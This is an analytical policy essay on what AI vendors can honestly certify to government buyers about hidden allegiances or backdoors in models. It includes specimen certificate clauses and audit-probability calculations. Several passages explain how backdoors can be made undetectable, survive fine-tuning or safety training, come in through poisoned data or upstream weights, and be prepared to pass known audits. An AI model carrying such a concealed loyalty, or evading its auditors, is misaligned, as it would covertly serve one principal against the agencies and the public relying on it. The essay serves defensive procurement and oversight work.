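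Companies often ignore the first premise, though it sounds obvious. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) complain that developers test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then overstate what the results show. They advise policymakers to demand evidence for the specific claim a company makes. A vendor that asked its model thirty questions about loyalty and then certified "no hidden allegiance" would make the same mistake.

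An absolute warranty against undetected allegiances only decides who bears the loss if the model has one. A vendor can honestly give it without knowing what is in the model. It therefore doesn't help a buyer tell a clean model from a compromised one, since a vendor unaware of the compromise could honestly sign the same warranty.

A second objection is that professionals routinely certify things without conclusive proof. A structural engineer certifies a bridge without testing it under every possible combination of lorries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of the auditing organisation AVERI, points out that aviation and nuclear power rely on "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty.

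This is a fair point, and it is consistent with the first premise, which lets an honest signer claim whatever confidence her evidence supports. The engineer can claim a lot of confidence because engineers know how often similar bridges fail, and nobody designed the steel to pass inspection and then give way. The officer has no comparable record of how often vendors' models have allegiances, and an attacker may have designed her company's model to pass inspection.

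### Is there any other kind of evidence?

The second premise may leave something out, such as what the officer knows about who would want to corrupt her model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that there are few plausible principals and that a defender has to catch a loyalty only once for each. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise calls the existence of a specific principal a "tractable defensive foothold". Both points help an auditor decide where to look, but neither is evidence about what is in this particular model.

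The officer could also compare her model with its competitors. The first of those essays predicts that loyalties will be uncorrelated across companies, so if three developers' models assess the same bids and only one keeps recommending a particular supplier, that model deserves investigation. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy from several developers and have employees use the models to check each other's work. This is good advice for a buyer, but it is another test, and it fails if the same principal has reached more than one developer. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. A state with people at three companies could plant the same loyalty in all three models.

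A more serious objection is that it is sometimes possible to remove something without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs that are there, even though nobody can see them, and does no harm if there are none. If a vendor could do the same to a model, the officer could honestly certify that no backdoor in it would still work, without knowing whether it ever had one. The argument's step from "cannot detect" to "cannot exclude" would then be wrong.

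Their test for a successful wash is that the treated model comes out essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. The vendor doesn't have to trust the original model, but the proofs require an assumption about the correct answers to the task, and the paper shows that every method needs one. It is hard to see what that assumption would be for a model that advises officials. The method also requires the original model to answer most ordinary inputs correctly, and a broad allegiance could slant a large share of those answers.

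Cruder defenses against backdoors offer weaker guarantees. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input. This works if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker will alter an input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it. The researchers also showed that an attacker can build some backdoors to survive if the customer trains the model a little further. A vendor that has fine-tuned another company's model therefore can't certify that the fine-tuning removed any backdoor already in it.

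So the second premise is incomplete in principle. A proven treatment would be a different kind of evidence, but nobody has one for the models that governments buy.

### What a perfect record of training would settle

Suppose proof of training worked for the largest models, which it doesn't yet. On 1 March the vendor fixes every input: the data, code, settings, starting weights and random numbers. A verifier later checks every step and gets exactly the weights the vendor is selling.

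The officer could then honestly certify that nobody altered the weights between 1 March and the end of training. That would exclude an insider who edited them directly or swapped in another checkpoint. The third premise is false for this kind of tampering, because it would have left a different record.

The record would not establish anything about the inputs themselves, such as planted web pages, conversations the chief executive ordered, or another developer's weights.

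The random numbers are also an input, and in some of the 2022 constructions the attacker tampers only with them. One remedy Goldwasser and colleagues suggest is having several servers generate the numbers jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

They consider another problem more serious. This kind of verification suits a customer who specifies the training and pays a vendor only for computing power. It is much harder when the vendor also supplies the expertise, as when an agency buys a language model. The vendor then decides what correct training is, and the verifier can confirm only that the vendor followed its own training procedure.

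The example does show that the officer can sometimes exclude a route by which a model could acquire an allegiance, even if she can't exclude the allegiance itself. "We trained this model from random starting weights" rules out inheritance through another developer's weights, and she doesn't need a perfect record to check it, because ordinary company records and the people who ran the training can confirm whether it is true. She couldn't rule out inheritance through text, because other models wrote some of what is on the web.

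### Undetectable by whom, and until when?

The third premise applies to an allegiance that "the signer can't detect", which depends on who the signer is, what tools she has and when she checks. An auditor with the weights may find something that the vendor's own testers missed. Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through safety training in January 2024, but by April the tools had improved enough that a simple probe could catch them.

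The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues are relative too, since they hold only against auditors with limited computing power. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes a similar claim about pretrained classifiers, where the attacker starts with a finished, clean model. The proof compares the backdoored model with copies of the clean one that have small random changes to their weights but classify every input the same way. Those copies are harmless, so a sound test has to pass them. No efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored model from the copies, so an efficient test that passes the copies has to pass the backdoored model too. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it would worry anyone who buys a classifier from a reseller, because the reseller could add a backdoor without having trained the classifier.

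Even a backdoor that no test can find may be discovered if somebody leaks the secret key, an accomplice confesses, or an official notices that one supplier has won forty contracts in a row. An investigator who still has the exact weights and training data can then check the suspicion. If the vendor has deleted them, the question may never be resolved.

The fourth step is therefore true only for a particular signer and date. This officer can't honestly establish today that the model has no undetected allegiance, but she can promise that the vendor will keep the weights, data and logs long enough for somebody else to settle the question. The government can generally sue under the False Claims Act for six years after a violation, and in some cases for up to ten, so ten years would be a sensible period to ask for.

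### How far clean audits move the odds

"Can't detect" is also rarely all or nothing. The third premise is strictly true only if an audit is just as likely to come out clean when the model has an allegiance as when it doesn't. Most audits are better than that. If *p* is the probability of an allegiance before the audit, *d* is the share of allegiances that the audit catches, and there are no false alarms, then the probability after a clean result is

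*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models have an allegiance and that an audit catches 40% of them. Nobody has measured these rates for real models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would have an allegiance. The audit would catch 40 and pass the other 60, along with the 9,900 clean ones. A model that passes would therefore have a 60 in 9,960 chance of having an allegiance, or about 0.6%.

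A second, independent check that catches 70% would find 42 of the remaining 60. That would leave 18 among 9,918 models, or about 0.18%.

Two clean results cut the risk that the model has an allegiance by more than four-fifths, to about one in 550, though they don't prove that it has none. An agency willing to accept a risk of one in 500 could reasonably object that this establishes absence well enough for its purposes. The officer can't honestly write "no allegiance", but what she can honestly write is still quite useful.

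The probability that the model has an undetected loyalty depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. The buyer has to choose the first, the probability before any audit. An agency that already distrusts the vendor's leadership might start at 20% instead of 1%, and the same two results would lower that to 4.3%. The officer can report the second, the audit's detection rate, but it is uncertain too. If an auditor found four of ten planted loyalties, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so a starting probability of 1% could fall to anywhere from 0.26% to 0.88% after the first audit.

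False alarms make little difference to a clean result. If the first audit also flagged 5% of clean models, the probability that a model which passed has an allegiance would rise only to 0.63%. But only 40 of the 535 models it flagged would have an allegiance, so an alarm should prompt an investigation rather than be treated as proof.

The weakest assumption is that the two checks are independent. The figure of 0.18% requires the second check to catch 70% of the allegiances *that got past the first*, and those are likely to be better hidden. The problem is much worse if an adversary knows about both checks, because he can run them before release and plant only a version that passes. The buyer could then infer very little about the model from the detection rates, because testers measured them on models that nobody had prepared in this way.

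If the second check caught only 10% of the allegiances that escaped the first, the buyer would still face a 0.54% chance of an undetected allegiance, only slightly lower than after one audit. If every adversary prepared for both checks and evaded them, that chance would still be 1% after two clean reports, the same as before any audit.

Checks can also fail together by accident, for instance if both auditors use the same AI model as a judge or the same list of principals. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for several audit teams with "no shared dependencies" at its highest level of assurance. Keeping the tests secret from the vendor also helps. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with an outside evaluator in which, according to three Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An insider or chief executive can't prepare for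 questions he hasn't seen, though he can still guess what kind they will be.

### When the signer is the one who knows

A chief executive who ordered an allegiance doesn't need a test to detect it. The third premise is false for him, because he remembers giving the order. He could be asked to sign this:

> "I have not ordered or approved any attempt to give this model an undisclosed loyalty, and I do not know of one."

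An executive knows whether he ordered a hidden allegiance to be trained into the model, so he can sign a statement that he did not, and he would be lying if he had. If the statement is true, it excludes an order from him, but the buyer has to take his word for it.

The denial is not a way to detect an allegiance, and it gives the buyer some evidence only if guilty executives are less likely than innocent ones to sign it. Suppose, again for illustration, that 30% of guilty executives would refuse and every innocent one would agree. A signature would then lower a 1% risk to 0.7%. A refusal would be far more revealing, but only if innocent people have no reason to refuse, so the denial should be limited to what the signer did and knows. If it also said that the model was free of allegiances, an honest executive could decline on his lawyer's advice, and a refusal would reveal less.

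The certificate mainly affects what happens afterwards. If nobody asks the executive, he has only kept a secret, and lawyers may argue for years over whether he had a duty to reveal it. Once he signs, he has told the government a specific lie. Any employee who helped him and later sees the certificate will know it is false and have something definite to report.

Everyone who can change the data or the weights could be asked to sign the same sentence, but it would deter some of them more than others. Banerjee and Aarne note that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies to an insider who works for a foreign government. Someone willing to risk prosecution for espionage won't worry much about signing a false certificate. Banerjee and Aarne are less sure how the law applies to an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model for anyone else. Prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer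 Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether it applies. A signed denial addressed to the agency would be most useful in this second case, because it would give prosecutors a simpler case to bring.

No denial reaches an outsider who poisoned a web page, or an engineer at an upstream developer, because neither of them signs anything.

### Could outside auditors make a flat denial true?

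The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), an American think tank, has proposed a way for AI companies to make a stronger statement. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* starts from a conflict of interest. The bodies best placed to test models for the US government are the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and the agencies' own red teams, all part of the executive branch. They have every reason to look for a model loyal to its developer or to a foreign state, but no such reason to look for one loyal to their own superiors.

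The executive branch could also pressure a company to build such a model. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading developers, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases, and security authorisations determine which products agencies may buy. FAI compares such pressure with the Biden White House's efforts to get social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts thought those efforts were probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them on standing, without deciding that question. A company might also bias its model without being asked, because it expects this to please the government.

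FAI therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or a new body. It would test both the models agencies use and their commercial versions. In another version of the article, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions.

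This part of the case is persuasive, and it shows that a certificate protects only a buyer who wants to know the truth. If the principal heads the agency buying the model, the vendor can deliver a disloyal model and a false certificate to someone who welcomes both. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* raises a related concern. Soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because they have values of their own, and AI systems that replace them may not. The paper proposes giving Congress a say in major deployments, much as the Senate has over senior appointments.

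But an evaluator that answers to Congress would have its own blind spot, since it would have little incentive to look for a model's loyalty to congressional leaders. FAI also warns that the access needed to check a model can be used to shape it. The new body would pose the same risk. It would be a useful addition to the executive's evaluators but a poor replacement for them.

FAI also claims that outside evaluation would benefit companies, because a company pressed by an official to plant a loyalty would have "a truthful reply that inserting one is not possible without detection". Dillingham and colleagues similarly write that the company "can credibly say any hidden objective would be detected".

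That reply would be false on present evidence. The article relies on the 2025 exercise with a planted objective, in which the one team that failed to find it could only query the model. A test of one model can't support a claim about every possible allegiance. If an audit catches 40% of allegiances, the reply would be wrong more often than right.

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives a good idea of what it would take to make the reply true. It defines four levels of assurance and describes what auditors could still miss at each.

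| Level | What the auditors get | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months of queries, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Months of deeper access, with staff interviews and samples of the training data | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Years of access to all models, training data and relevant records | Several million dollars a year | Collusion between several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware |
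| 4 | Continuous verification, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

A company would need something like level 4 to make the reply FAI has in mind. The framework rates level 3 as very difficult today and level 4 as infeasible. It gives late 2027 as a possible date for level 4 if serious investment starts soon, but says that even then no verification system gives absolute guarantees. Its sample conclusions for the top two levels are also narrower than FAI's. At level 3, auditors might confirm that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but somebody could plant an allegiance in a much smaller run or in a disclosed one.

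It also matters which model is tested. FAI proposes that independent researchers start testing commercial models now, because congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public. That works for those offices, but developers also make special versions for particular customers and install some of them in the customers' own data centres. An official who wanted a loyal model would presumably ask for the loyalty in his own agency's version, which outside researchers can't buy.

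It also matters who chooses the auditor. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes developers commissioning their own audits as a conflict of interest. It proposes making them buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. This is sensible for accidents that everybody can see, but it would work badly for allegiances, because an insurer never has to pay for one that nobody discovers.

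FAI's proposal can work with a weaker reply. An official who asks for a secret loyalty wants to be sure that it will stay secret. The company can already truthfully answer, "We can't promise that nobody would find it," and a congressional evaluator would make that answer considerably more frightening. The evaluator would know which principals to test for, because only a limited number of people in the executive branch have the power to make such a demand. Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed even when they knew the principal's name, but they could only query the model. An official who faced even a 40% chance of exposure before Congress might well decide not to ask.

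### What each kind of statement does about each source

The table assumes that the signer has the evidence each statement implies. It also assumes that the signer is honest, except where a statement matters because the signer might not be. A statement "excludes" a source if its truth means an allegiance could not have come from there. It makes an allegiance "punishable" if somebody would have to pay or could be prosecuted once the allegiance came to light. The absolute denial appears only as a warranty, because nobody can yet honestly sign it as a finding.

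| Statement | Ordered by leadership | Planted by an insider | Planted by an outsider through data | Inherited from an upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute warranty that the model has no allegiance | Makes punishable | Makes punishable | Makes punishable | Makes punishable |
| Chief executive's denial of his own involvement | Makes punishable | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
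| The same denial from everyone who can change the data or weights | Makes punishable | Makes punishable | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
| What named people know after a stated inquiry | Makes punishable, if the leaders are among them | Makes less likely | Leaves untouched | Makes less likely, if the upstream developer answers |
| Two people approved every change | Leaves untouched | Makes less likely | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
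| Filters and reviewers checked the training data | Leaves untouched, unless the reviewers are independent | Makes less likely | Makes less likely | Leaves untouched |
| The vendor trained from random starting weights | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Excludes inheritance through weights, but not through text |
| A verifier replayed all the training from fixed inputs | Excludes later changes to the weights, but not orders carried out through the inputs | Excludes later changes to the weights, but not tampering with the inputs | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
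| An independent audit found nothing, with its detection rate stated | Makes less likely, if the leaders couldn't prepare for the tests | Makes less likely | Makes less likely | Makes less likely |

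## A specimen certificate, clause by clause

None of those statements is enough by itself, so a useful certificate has to combine several. The contracts officer might look for a template to copy, and two are particularly relevant, one European and one American.

### What existing templates offer

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a schedule that a public body can attach to its contract with an AI supplier. Its use is voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. GSA's final clause is mandatory for the sales it covers. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk quote or describe most of the relevant terms.

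| | European clauses | GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The supplier "ensures" that its data are, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" | "Reasonable efforts" to train the model to prioritise accuracy |
| Other companies' work | The supplier describes any third-party models it used and how it modified them | "Best efforts" at due diligence on subcontractors |
| Tests | The supplier hands over dated reports, signed by the people responsible | The government may run its own automated assessments |
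| Reporting a breach | When the supplier "considers or has reason to consider" that the system doesn't conform | Within 72 hours of "actual knowledge" of a material violation |

The European wording on breaches is better for the buyer, because a supplier with good reason for suspicion can't wait until it is certain.

Neither template directly requires a vendor to disclose whether anyone planted an allegiance. GSA's clause comes closest, because contractors must disclose, after due diligence, whether the model was changed for a foreign government, but it doesn't cover changes made for a domestic principal. The European clauses mention poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components in an annex on security. But the annex covers only attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which excludes a chief executive, and it requires countermeasures only "where appropriate". Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful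 progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the clauses for containing no substantive requirements by design. The annex on accuracy, for instance, leaves the buyer to describe the accuracy it requires. An agency worried about allegiances would have to write its own terms.

### The certificate

The ten clauses below are the author's illustration, with an imaginary vendor and made-up figures. The vendor trained version 4.2 of its model between 1 January and 31 August and is selling it to one federal agency, which will use it to help assess bids. In these clauses, "hidden allegiance" means an implanted one, regardless of who implanted it.

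> 1\. The weights we delivered are those of version 4.2 and have the hash in Annex A. Annex A also contains the standing instructions and safeguards we supply with them.

To certify this clause, the vendor needs the approved file, the delivered copy and matching hashes for the two. One altered number in the delivered copy would make the clause false. The clause has no qualifier because the vendor can check it completely. The instructions belong in the annex because telling a model to prefer one bidder can have much the same effect as training it to.

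> 2\. Annex B lists every training run that our logs record for version 4.2. We compared the logs with the total time our chips were busy and could not account for 0.2% of that time.

To certify this clause, the vendor needs its run logs and a separate measurement of chip use. An unlisted run in the logs or a discrepancy above 0.2% would make the clause false. The agency would prefer "these were the only runs", but the officer can't know that. On 100,000 chips, 0.2% is about 144,000 chip-hours a month. That is more than enough for some secret fine-tuning, but the agency can at least see how much compute was unaccounted for.

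> 3\. Annex C gives the source of every training file and the filters we ran on it, except for 4% of the pre-training data, whose records we have lost. We did not inspect the two datasets we bought from other companies. We know of no other gaps in these records.

This clause is false if it gives a wrong source or omits a gap the vendor knew about. Before signing, the vendor should check the source records against the list of hashed files to find any file without a source. Only the clause's last sentence is limited to what the vendor knows, because nobody can list gaps they haven't noticed. The European phrase "to the best extent possible" is much less useful, because a vendor with terrible records could accept it without revealing where those records fail.

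> 4\. We did not start from another developer's weights. Annex D lists every model, including our own, that we used to write training text, filter data or score answers. We do not know which models wrote the text we bought or collected from the web.

The vendor can support the first sentence with its start-up code, its earliest checkpoint and the people who ran the job. The second is riskier because it is false if one engineer used an unlisted chatbot to write a few hundred examples, so the vendor needs logs of model use and should ask its staff about it. The words "that we used" limit the promise to what the vendor can find out, and the third sentence states what that leaves out. The second sentence adds "including our own" because the European clauses require a description only of *third-party* models, so a supplier could omit an earlier model of its own that had passed on an allegiance.

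> 5\. Between 1 January and 31 August, 212 people had permission to change the training code, the data or the weights. We have given their names to the auditor.

The vendor needs the access lists from every system involved. It could easily forget the administrators of the storage machines, and missing a 213th person would make the clause false. The clause covers only people who had permission to change the weights, because the officer can't know how many others could have done so with a stolen password. Only the auditor sees the names, because a foreign intelligence service could use the list to decide whom to recruit.

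> 6\. Two of these people approved every recorded change except the 37 in Annex E. A second person has since reviewed 31 of those. We no longer have the files needed to review the other six.

The vendor should search the whole approval log with software before signing, since a 38th exception would make the clause false. The qualifier "recorded" is uncomfortable because an insider would try to leave no record, but the officer can't vouch for unrecorded changes. An agency should probably be more suspicious of a vendor that reports no exceptions in eight months than of one that reports 37.

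> 7\. Between 1 and 20 September, an independent auditor tested version 4.2 for hidden allegiances. The auditor had a full copy of the weights and all the post-training data, and we could not veto any test or finding. It has sent its report directly to the agency.

In this clause the vendor certifies what access it gave the auditor and leaves the auditor to vouch for the results. The vendor must hold the audit contract and a record of what it handed over. If it held back even one dataset, the clause is false. The clause needs no qualifier because the vendor controlled the access.

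The auditor might report that it tested the model for loyalty to thirty named principals and found none. It might add that the same methods caught four of ten allegiances it had planted in other models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. The vendor can see these conclusions but not the thirty names or the test prompts, so an insider can't use the names or prompts to prepare the next version for the test.

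> 8\. We completed the inquiry described in Annex F on 28 September. The nine people named there, including the chief executive, know of no attempt to give this model a hidden allegiance, and of no unresolved report or test result that suggests one. Each has signed a separate statement that he or she did not order or approve such an attempt.

The officer needs nine signed answers and the inquiry file. The clause is false if any of the nine people knew of an attempt, even a failed one, or if the vendor skipped part of the inquiry. It is limited to what the nine know because they can't vouch for what strangers did to a web page. Without the phrase about unresolved reports, the head of security could sign while she was still looking into an unexplained checkpoint replacement, arguing that a suspicion isn't knowledge.

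> 9\. This certificate does not establish that version 4.2 has no hidden allegiance. Our checks could miss an allegiance that needs a trigger nobody tried, that the model learned from ordinary-looking text, that somebody designed to pass this kind of audit, or that our leadership ordered and introduced through properly approved training data.

To write this clause, the vendor needs an honest account from its engineers and the auditor of what their methods miss. The clause is hard to falsify, because that would take a check that could rule out everything it lists. But it could easily mislead: if the chief executive had ordered an allegiance, "could miss" would be a half-truth of the kind the Supreme Court described in *Escobar*. The list is specific because the agency would learn nothing from a general warning that no system is perfectly secure, which is true of every product on the market.

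> 10\. If anyone working for us finds evidence that this certificate was wrong, or that the model may have a hidden allegiance, we will tell the agency within 72 hours, even if we have not confirmed it. For ten years we will keep the delivered weights, a checkpoint from each stage of training, the training data, the code and the logs, and let the agency's auditor examine them. If the law requires us to delete anything, we will tell the agency what it was and keep its hash.

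These are promises about the future, so breaking them later doesn't make them false on the day the vendor signs. But a vendor that signs while planning to delete the data is lying about its intentions. The vendor needs the storage, a named person in charge of it and a way for junior staff to report problems before it signs. The 72 hours start when anyone finds evidence, which gives the vendor a reason to make reporting easy.

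GSA's June draft required contractors to keep logs and forensic images for at least 90 days after a security incident, as quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). That may be long enough to investigate a break-in, but an allegiance might not be discovered for years. At roughly four bytes a token, even 100 trillion tokens of text take up about 400 terabytes, which a company able to train on that much can afford to store for ten years. Keeping the weights from every step would be far more expensive, so the clause covers only one checkpoint from each stage.

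The agency should export its own conversations with the model before the contract ends, because they may be the best record of whether the model favoured a bidder. They count as government data, which the contractor must delete at the end of the contract under GSA's final clause unless the contracting officer directs otherwise.

### The promise to pay

The certificate contains no indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. The vendor makes that promise in a separate document:

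> If version 4.2 had a hidden allegiance when we delivered it, we will pay the agency's costs of investigating it, replacing the model and redoing the affected work, up to $40 million, even if we could not have found the allegiance. If the agency has reasonable grounds to suspect an allegiance and we have not kept the materials listed in clause 10, we must prove that there was none. We are promising to cover these costs, not certifying that the model has no hidden allegiance.

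If the vendor put this promise among the ten clauses, a hurried official might read it as an eleventh finding. The vendor can make the promise honestly without any evidence about the model, but it needs the money or insurance to keep it. The cap lets an insurer price the risk, however roughly. The second sentence discourages the vendor from destroying evidence. Nobody can prove that a model has no allegiance, so a vendor that had deleted the data would usually have to pay.

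Existing templates offer much less. The supplier's indemnity in the European clauses covers only third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, so an agency that awarded contracts on slanted advice would have to rely on the main contract. GSA's final clause makes a contractor pay decommissioning costs after a termination for cause, but FedScoop reports a cap of 25% of the affected order, or $1 million on a $4 million order. That might pay for removing the model, but the clause was not meant to pay for repeating the competitions in which the model had favoured one bidder.

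### Two drafts that need repair

An anxious agency might ask the officer to sign this instead:

> The vendor certifies that the model is free, and will remain free, of bias, backdoors and hidden allegiances from any source.

Nobody who understood the evidence could honestly sign it as a statement of fact. "Will remain free" also covers updates that the vendor hasn't made yet, and "bias" could cover an accidental slant in a single answer. The agency probably wants to know what the vendor found, to receive compensation if the model is disloyal, and to hear about later problems. It can get all of that in separate sentences:

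> An independent auditor found no hidden allegiance in version 4.2, using methods that caught four of ten planted ones. If the model had a hidden allegiance when we delivered it, we will pay the losses listed in Schedule 1. We will report any later evidence of one within 72 hours.

GSA had to make a similar change. Its June draft said that the model "must be truthful" when users ask for facts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, pointed out that no available model can guarantee this. GSA's final clause requires "reasonable efforts" instead. A contractor can honestly agree to that, but GSA still doesn't know how often the model is wrong. It could have asked for the error rate on an agreed test. The sentence that requires "reasonable efforts" also says, without qualification, that the model "must acknowledge uncertainty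 where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", which no current model does every time.

A nervous vendor would make the opposite mistake:

> To the undersigned's actual knowledge, without any duty to inquire, the vendor has made commercially reasonable efforts, consistent with industry practice, designed to reduce the risk of material unauthorised changes to the model.

The agency could prove this sentence false only by showing that the signer personally knew the vendor's efforts fell short of an industry practice that hardly exists yet. "Unauthorised" excludes anything the chief executive approved, and "material" lets the vendor ignore a small edit to the data. The sentence could be true even if the model had four allegiances, one from each source.

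The repair replaces the vendor's efforts with what people did, and the undersigned with people who would know:

> Two people approved every recorded change to version 4.2 except the 37 in Annex E. After the inquiry described in Annex F, the nine people named there, including the chief executive, know of no attempt to give the model a hidden allegiance.

An agency can test any draft sentence by asking the vendor what document would prove it false. A log entry with only one approver, or an email to the chief executive, would disprove the repaired version. It is hard to think of any document that would disprove the original.

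### A reseller's version

Suppose a company with twelve employees builds its bid-assessment product on another developer's open weights. It can't sign most of the full certificate, but it could sign this:

> We downloaded the base model from its developer's website on 3 May. Its hash, in Annex A, matches the one the developer published. We fine-tuned it on the 20,000 examples in Annex B, which our own staff wrote, and added the instructions in Annex C. We made no other changes. The developer has not published its training data or code. We sent it the questions in Annex D on 10 May and have received no answer. We do not know how it trained the model, who could change it or whether the model has a hidden allegiance. We do not claim that our fine-tuning would have removed one. We compared our product with two models from unrelated developers on 2,000 sample bids. Annex E lists every supplier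 that our product favoured more often than either of the other models did. We will keep our copy of the base model and our records for ten years. If we receive any evidence that the model has a hidden allegiance, we will tell the agency within 72 hours.

To support the certificate, the company needs its download record, its examples, a copy of its letter and the results of the comparison. The first paragraph is false if an employee took some examples from a chatbot, and the third is false if the company left an embarrassing supplier off the list. The company can make these statements without a knowledge qualifier because it did the work itself. "To our knowledge, the base model has no hidden allegiance" would also be true, but it would sound reassuring even though the company knows nothing about the matter.

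This is close to what contractors say they can provide. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that a company in this position can document its own settings, check the documents it gives the model to consult and sample the model's answers. It added that large developers don't write individual attestations for each customer's contract. It proposed that GSA instead negotiate terms with the leading developers and publish a list of those it had accepted. That would help with commercial models, since GSA has more bargaining power than a twelve-person company, but it would do little for open weights whose publisher sells nothing to the government.

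The reseller could certify more if it chose a different base model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that GSA's final clause distinguishes open-weight models, whose training code and data are not public, from "fully open" models, whose code and datasets anyone can inspect. A reseller using a fully open model could search the training data for the names of likely principals and report what it found. It shouldn't imply that the model is safe because its data are public, since perhaps nobody has read them.

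A company of this size also can't honestly promise $40 million. It should promise only what it or its insurer can pay, and the agency should agree in writing to bear the rest.

### Cost, trade secrets and false comfort

The full certificate would be expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the price of a deep audit at $1 million or more. Ten planted allegiances would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. To estimate a rate of about 40% to within ten percentage points, the auditor would need more than 90 test models. An auditor could reuse the test models for several vendors, although results on one developer's model are weaker evidence about another's. The vendor would also need a new certificate for each new version of its model.

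The European Commission's clauses divide the cost of an audit fairly. The buyer pays for any auditor it hires and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for cooperating, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit uncovers a breach. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft required 30 days' notice before a contractor replaced a model, which would leave room for the specimen's 20-day audit. The full certificate isn't worth the money for a model that drafts routine emails, but it makes more sense for one that assesses bids, writes security software or advises on intelligence. The reseller's version costs much less, because it mostly draws on records that a competent company would keep anyway.

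Vendors will also object that the annexes contain trade secrets. Letson and colleagues report that the June draft expressly excused contractors from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets. A vendor could still withhold these from the agency and sign all ten clauses, since hashes, totals and summaries are enough for the agency and the auditor can see the rest in confidence. The auditor's access creates a security risk, because the weights are worth stealing. The vendor can reduce that risk by having the auditor work at the vendor's premises, on machines with no outside connection.

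The objection about false comfort is harder to answer. An official who receives ten clauses and a thick set of annexes may file them and assume that somebody has cleared the model. The disclaimer in clause 9 is meant to prevent this, but people skip disclaimers. The vendor could print that clause first and call the document a "statement of training and testing", which sounds less like an approval. Nobody has tested whether either change would make officials more careful.

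Comparing vendors could make the problem worse, because a dishonest vendor that reports no exceptions looks better than an honest one that admits to lost records and 37 exceptions. If the agency marks the honest vendor down, others will learn to stop looking for exceptions. The agency should instead ask what each vendor did to find them, and have the auditor check a sample of the logs.

The agency should also keep its other precautions after it receives a certificate. It can require an official to explain each award without citing the model's advice, and it can have another developer's model assess the same bids. Under GSA's final clause, the government can run its own tests for bias and suspend use of the model at any time, whatever the vendor has signed.
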